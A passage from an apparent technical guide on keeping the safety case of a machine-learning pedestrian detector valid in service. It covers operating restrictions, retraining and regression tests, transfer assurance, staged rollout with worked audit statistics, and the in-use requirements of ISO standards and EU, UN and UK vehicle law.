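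*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that an operating restriction can sometimes deal with such a change without altering the model. Engineers then narrow the scope of the safety case to match. For the fleet, the upper bound on the daytime miss rate at 95% confidence is 0.34%, within the 0.5% limit. The engineers therefore propose a claim that covers only daylight, and somebody outside the project agrees to it. The vehicles return to 15 km/h by day and stay at 8 km/h in the dark.

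The restriction works only if each vehicle can detect when it is dark. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine four cases: approaching the boundary of the envelope from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, detect it wrongly, or keep its last answer for too long or too short a time. Their example is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and cannot detect when sleet has become snow.

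A site vehicle with a simple light threshold could switch speed every few seconds as it passes under lamps. To prevent this, the fleet's vehicles slow as soon as their light sensors read below 50 lux, but speed up only after ten minutes above 100 lux. They also slow at sunset by the clock, in case a sensor fails. The engineers should have tested this rule at dusk before release, including under the brightest lamps on site.

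### Repairing a camera or withdrawing the fleet

Repair has a great advantage over retraining because it can make the old evidence apply again. If a knocked camera caused the misses, realigning it restores the condition in which the engineers validated the detector. The workshop has to prove that the repair worked, allowing for error in its measurements. If the target board measures alignment to within 0.1°, a camera should pass only if its measured misalignment is below 0.4°, since A2 allows 0.5°. A new lens cover from another supplier is a change rather than a repair, because it may scatter more light in low sun even if the image looks sharp under the depot's lamps.

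The operator should withdraw the whole fleet when nobody can explain the misses, or when the detector's backup protection also fails, for example because a software fault stops every laser scanner from triggering the brakes. The site has to decide in advance who can order the withdrawal without asking permission, and how materials will move while the vehicles are out of service. A drill would show how long withdrawal takes. If the last vehicle parks after 40 minutes, the fleet could have up to 280 more encounters before then.

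### The Adelard template for change

A restriction at night costs the site money, so the engineers also start work on release 4, a model retrained on images that include dark blue overalls. Bloomfield and colleagues base the Adelard template for adaptation on an international standard for the dependability of open systems. The template divides the argument for a change such as release 4 into three claims.

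The first claim is that the agreed change is adequate. To support it, engineers assess how the change affects requirements and hazards across the whole system, since a new model may need new monitors. The people affected also have to agree to the change. For release 4, "detect people in dark blue" is an incomplete requirement because it omits everything that must stay as good as before.

The template's second claim is that engineers implement and deploy the change correctly, and it treats learned and conventional components separately. Conventional components can follow an established process, while a retrained model needs regression tests to check that it still does what the old one did. If deployment has to happen in phases, the engineers must also show that vehicles with different versions can work together safely. The safety case is then updated and signed off.

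The third claim is that the organisation can keep making changes. It needs procedures for urgent faults, security updates and new laws, and for retiring the system. Those procedures will eventually need changing too, as will the procedures for changing them. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this regress by considering only changes to the procedures for the system and its supporting infrastructure.

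Their defeaters include these:

| Defeater | Suggested mitigation | What it means for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace a requirement to part of the model | More testing, including regression tests | No engineer can point to the parameters that handle dark clothing |
| Suitable test cases are hard to define | Use the impact analysis to choose them | The tests must include orange jackets as well as dark blue overalls |
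| Nobody knows how to accept the updated system | Requirements that a non-specialist can follow | The site manager can judge "misses per 1,000 people" |
| The change is too complex to specify | Risk analysis, more testing and limited deployment | The engineers list what must stay the same and test it |
| Changes come too often for the process | Continuous monitoring, and agreed ranges for parameters | Monthly releases would overtake their own test results |

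The template lists limited deployment as a mitigation for several defeaters. Limited deployment exposes fewer people, but they still encounter a vehicle whose safety is in doubt, so it should follow other evidence rather than replace it.

The last defeater is the hardest for a company that retrains often. Labelling 6,000 encounters at five minutes each takes 500 hours, or about seven weeks for two people. With monthly releases, the next model would arrive before the results for the last one. An agreed range can help when only one setting changes, such as the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove detections, so testing the detector at 0.40 and 0.50 gives limits on both misses and false alarms for every threshold in between. Nobody knows a safe range for retraining, which changes millions of parameters at once, so the fleet would do better with two releases a year.

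Slow approval is also risky. Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system alone, which may be greater. Suppose release 4 takes 11 weeks to train and check. With 1,000 night encounters a day, release 3 would miss about 4,900 people in the dark in that time. If the vehicles were still driving at 15 km/h, operators would be under strong pressure to install release 4 early, without knowing whether it was better. Restricting the vehicles to 8 km/h makes the wait tolerable.

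### Why retraining breaks the old evidence

The validation result applies only to release 3, not to a retrained model. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many kinds of image, so a change that improves results for people in dark blue overalls can worsen them for other people. Picardi and colleagues write that even small changes in the data may affect a model unpredictably, and that current practice would therefore require a full new assessment. Developers usually retrain on a mixture of old and new data to help the model keep what it had learned, but this does not guarantee that it will.

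A regression test can hide such losses. Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to show that the new version has the same level of performance as the old one. Suppose the engineers replay the 3,000 validation encounters through both releases:

| | Release 4 detects | Release 4 misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Release 3 detects** | 2,989 | 5 |
| **Release 3 misses** | 5 | 1 |

Each release misses six people, so the overall miss rate is unchanged at 0.2%. But release 4 misses five people whom release 3 detected. If all five were carrying ladders, and the test contained only 20 people with ladders, release 4 has a serious weakness that release 3 lacked. The engineers should compare the releases case by case and look at every new miss.

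The engineers also need fresh recordings to test the retrained model, because a team that keeps retraining until the model passes the same 3,000 encounters has in effect trained it on them. The welder recordings pose a similar problem, since images of one person on one night are nearly identical. The engineers should therefore keep whole nights, and preferably some of the welders, out of the training data.

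The monitors also need updating after retraining. Engineers have to reset the threshold on learned confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues warn may be impractical in some applications. The same applies to a distance monitor, because the new network may compute different features. The monitor for unfamiliar clothing should treat dark blue as familiar only once the new validation includes it.

### Transferring assurance to a retrained model

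Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which aims to match the effort of reassessment to the size of the change. It borrows from transfer learning, in which developers freeze large parts of a network and train only the rest on new data. Transfer assurance has three stages. Before release, engineers build the safety case with AMLAS, the York guidance for learned components, and use the case's assumptions and evidence to decide what to monitor. After an alarm, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects and choose a strategy for updating it. This needs human judgement, so the researchers do not expect anyone to automate it. Finally, the engineers retrain the model, repeat only the affected AMLAS activities, and rebuild the monitors and the written justification for each.

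If the model has to recognise a new subclass of object, for example, the engineers collect a small set of images and relabel some old ones. They have to justify the new images and labels, but perhaps not the historic data or the frozen parts of the model.

This argument is convincing for the data, because retraining does not make the labels on last year's images any less accurate. It is less convincing for the frozen layers. They still compute the same features, but the retrained layers can use those features differently for every image, including images of people in orange. The engineers can therefore reuse the labelled recordings but not the old scores. Replaying the recordings through a new model takes little effort compared with labelling them.

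The proposal is a concept that no experiment has tested. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partially assuring a model that developers retrain in steps. They also know of no guidance on whether to collect new data, label subclasses or restrict the scope when a model does badly on one group. Until a strategy for partial assurance exists, an engineer who skips part of the reassessment has to justify each omission separately.

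### From shadow mode to a conditional return

Release 4 passes its regression test, and in May the engineers install it in shadow mode alongside release 3. Labellers check every case in which just one of the two reports a person. In 14,000 night encounters, release 4 alone detects 850 people and release 3 alone detects 38. The difference between their miss rates is

(850 − 38) / 14,000 = 5.8 percentage points

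People whom both releases miss add equally to both miss rates, so they don't affect the difference between the rates. The engineers can therefore measure the improvement without a random audit, but they still need one to measure release 4's total miss rate.

The restriction also makes the shadow results look too good. A vehicle at 8 km/h captures almost twice as many images per metre as one at 15 km/h, and the images are less blurred. The engineers therefore score release 4 on every second image, and repeat some encounters at 15 km/h on a closed road with volunteers wearing dark blue.

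The random audit covers 3,000 encounters by day and 3,000 by night. Release 4 misses 4 and 15 of them. The engineers calculate each upper bound at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95%. The bounds are 0.34% by day and 0.82% by night. The bound on the overall miss rate then depends on the share of encounters in the dark:

| Share in the dark | Bound on the overall miss rate |
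|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.49% |
| 40% | 0.53% |

Release 4 is good enough for summer and autumn but not yet for December. Allowing its use only in those two seasons is better than refusing it until it suits every month, provided the claim states this restriction and somebody enforces it.

In the second half of June, the engineers install release 4 on five vehicles and let them drive at 15 km/h at night. Over two weeks these vehicles have 14,000 encounters, and auditors check an extra 100 a day. In the 1,400 they check, they would expect about 3 misses at a miss rate of 0.2% and 14 at 1%. The engineers agree to remove the release if the auditors find 7 or more misses. A detector with a 0.2% miss rate would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one with a 1% miss rate would almost always fail. The 1% detector would miss 140 people during the trial, compared with 1,400 if the engineers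 had installed it on the whole fleet. Since June nights are short, a separate limit should apply to encounters in the dark.

Engineers also need to rehearse rolling back a release. If they reinstall release 3, they must also restore its monitor thresholds and the 8 km/h night-time speed limit. Running the old model with the new speed limit would be especially dangerous.

The five vehicles pass, and the new claim reads:

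> From 1 July to 31 October 2027, detector release 4 will miss no more than 0.5% of the fleet's pedestrian encounters in any calendar month when at most 30% of those encounters happen in the dark. From 1 November, vehicles drive at no more than 8 km/h in the dark unless a new audit supports a higher speed. The site manager gives four weeks' notice of any new workwear. If a crew arrives in new workwear without notice, the 8 km/h night limit applies again that day.

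All the assumptions of the original claim still apply, including its camera, map and weather conditions. The date of 1 November is included because nobody knows a month's share of dark encounters until the month is over. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not those who bear it. On this site the welders bear the risk, so their safety representative should see the figures before the vehicles speed up.

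### What standards and the law require in service

Two international documents describe good practice for road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. It includes activities during operation, such as monitoring vehicles in the field for hazards that developers had not recognised. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, also covers measures during operation. Neither is law in itself. Aslam and colleagues object that ISO 21448 assumes exhaustive, well-defined requirements, which are often impossible for learned perception because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like pixel by pixel.

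The European Union (EU) has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The preamble to these rules, Regulation 2022/1426, calls for manufacturers to document that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable safety risks "during the ADS lifetime". Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and report EU "in-use data" to the authorities that approve vehicles.

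In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a wider set of regulations for automated driving, which is close to taking effect. Manufacturers will need audited safety management over the system's full life cycle and must carry out "continuous performance monitoring and reporting" (UN News, 2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the March draft requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor operation, to "investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences to authorities", and to use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. A drop in a detector's accuracy could therefore lead to changes in the hazard analysis even if it caused no accident.

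The rules exist in two versions. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the version made under a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for such recognition. Neither version covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD.

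The 1958 version, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, which would be the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore still has to choose and defend its own limit on missed pedestrians. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed additions, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that include an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet.

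Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of the arrangements needed to implement it are not yet in place. The Act's safety framework is meant to ensure that vehicles "remain safe once deployed", according to *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport's consultation on the safety principles that will guide decisions under the Act. The framework will include "powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance" and an independent investigation function, according to the full consultation document.

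Permits for automated passenger services have been available under the Act since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation, including vehicle authorisation, in the second half of 2027. The details of in-use supervision are also unsettled. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covered in-use regulation, sanctions and incident investigation. It closed in March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* found no formal government response by the summer.
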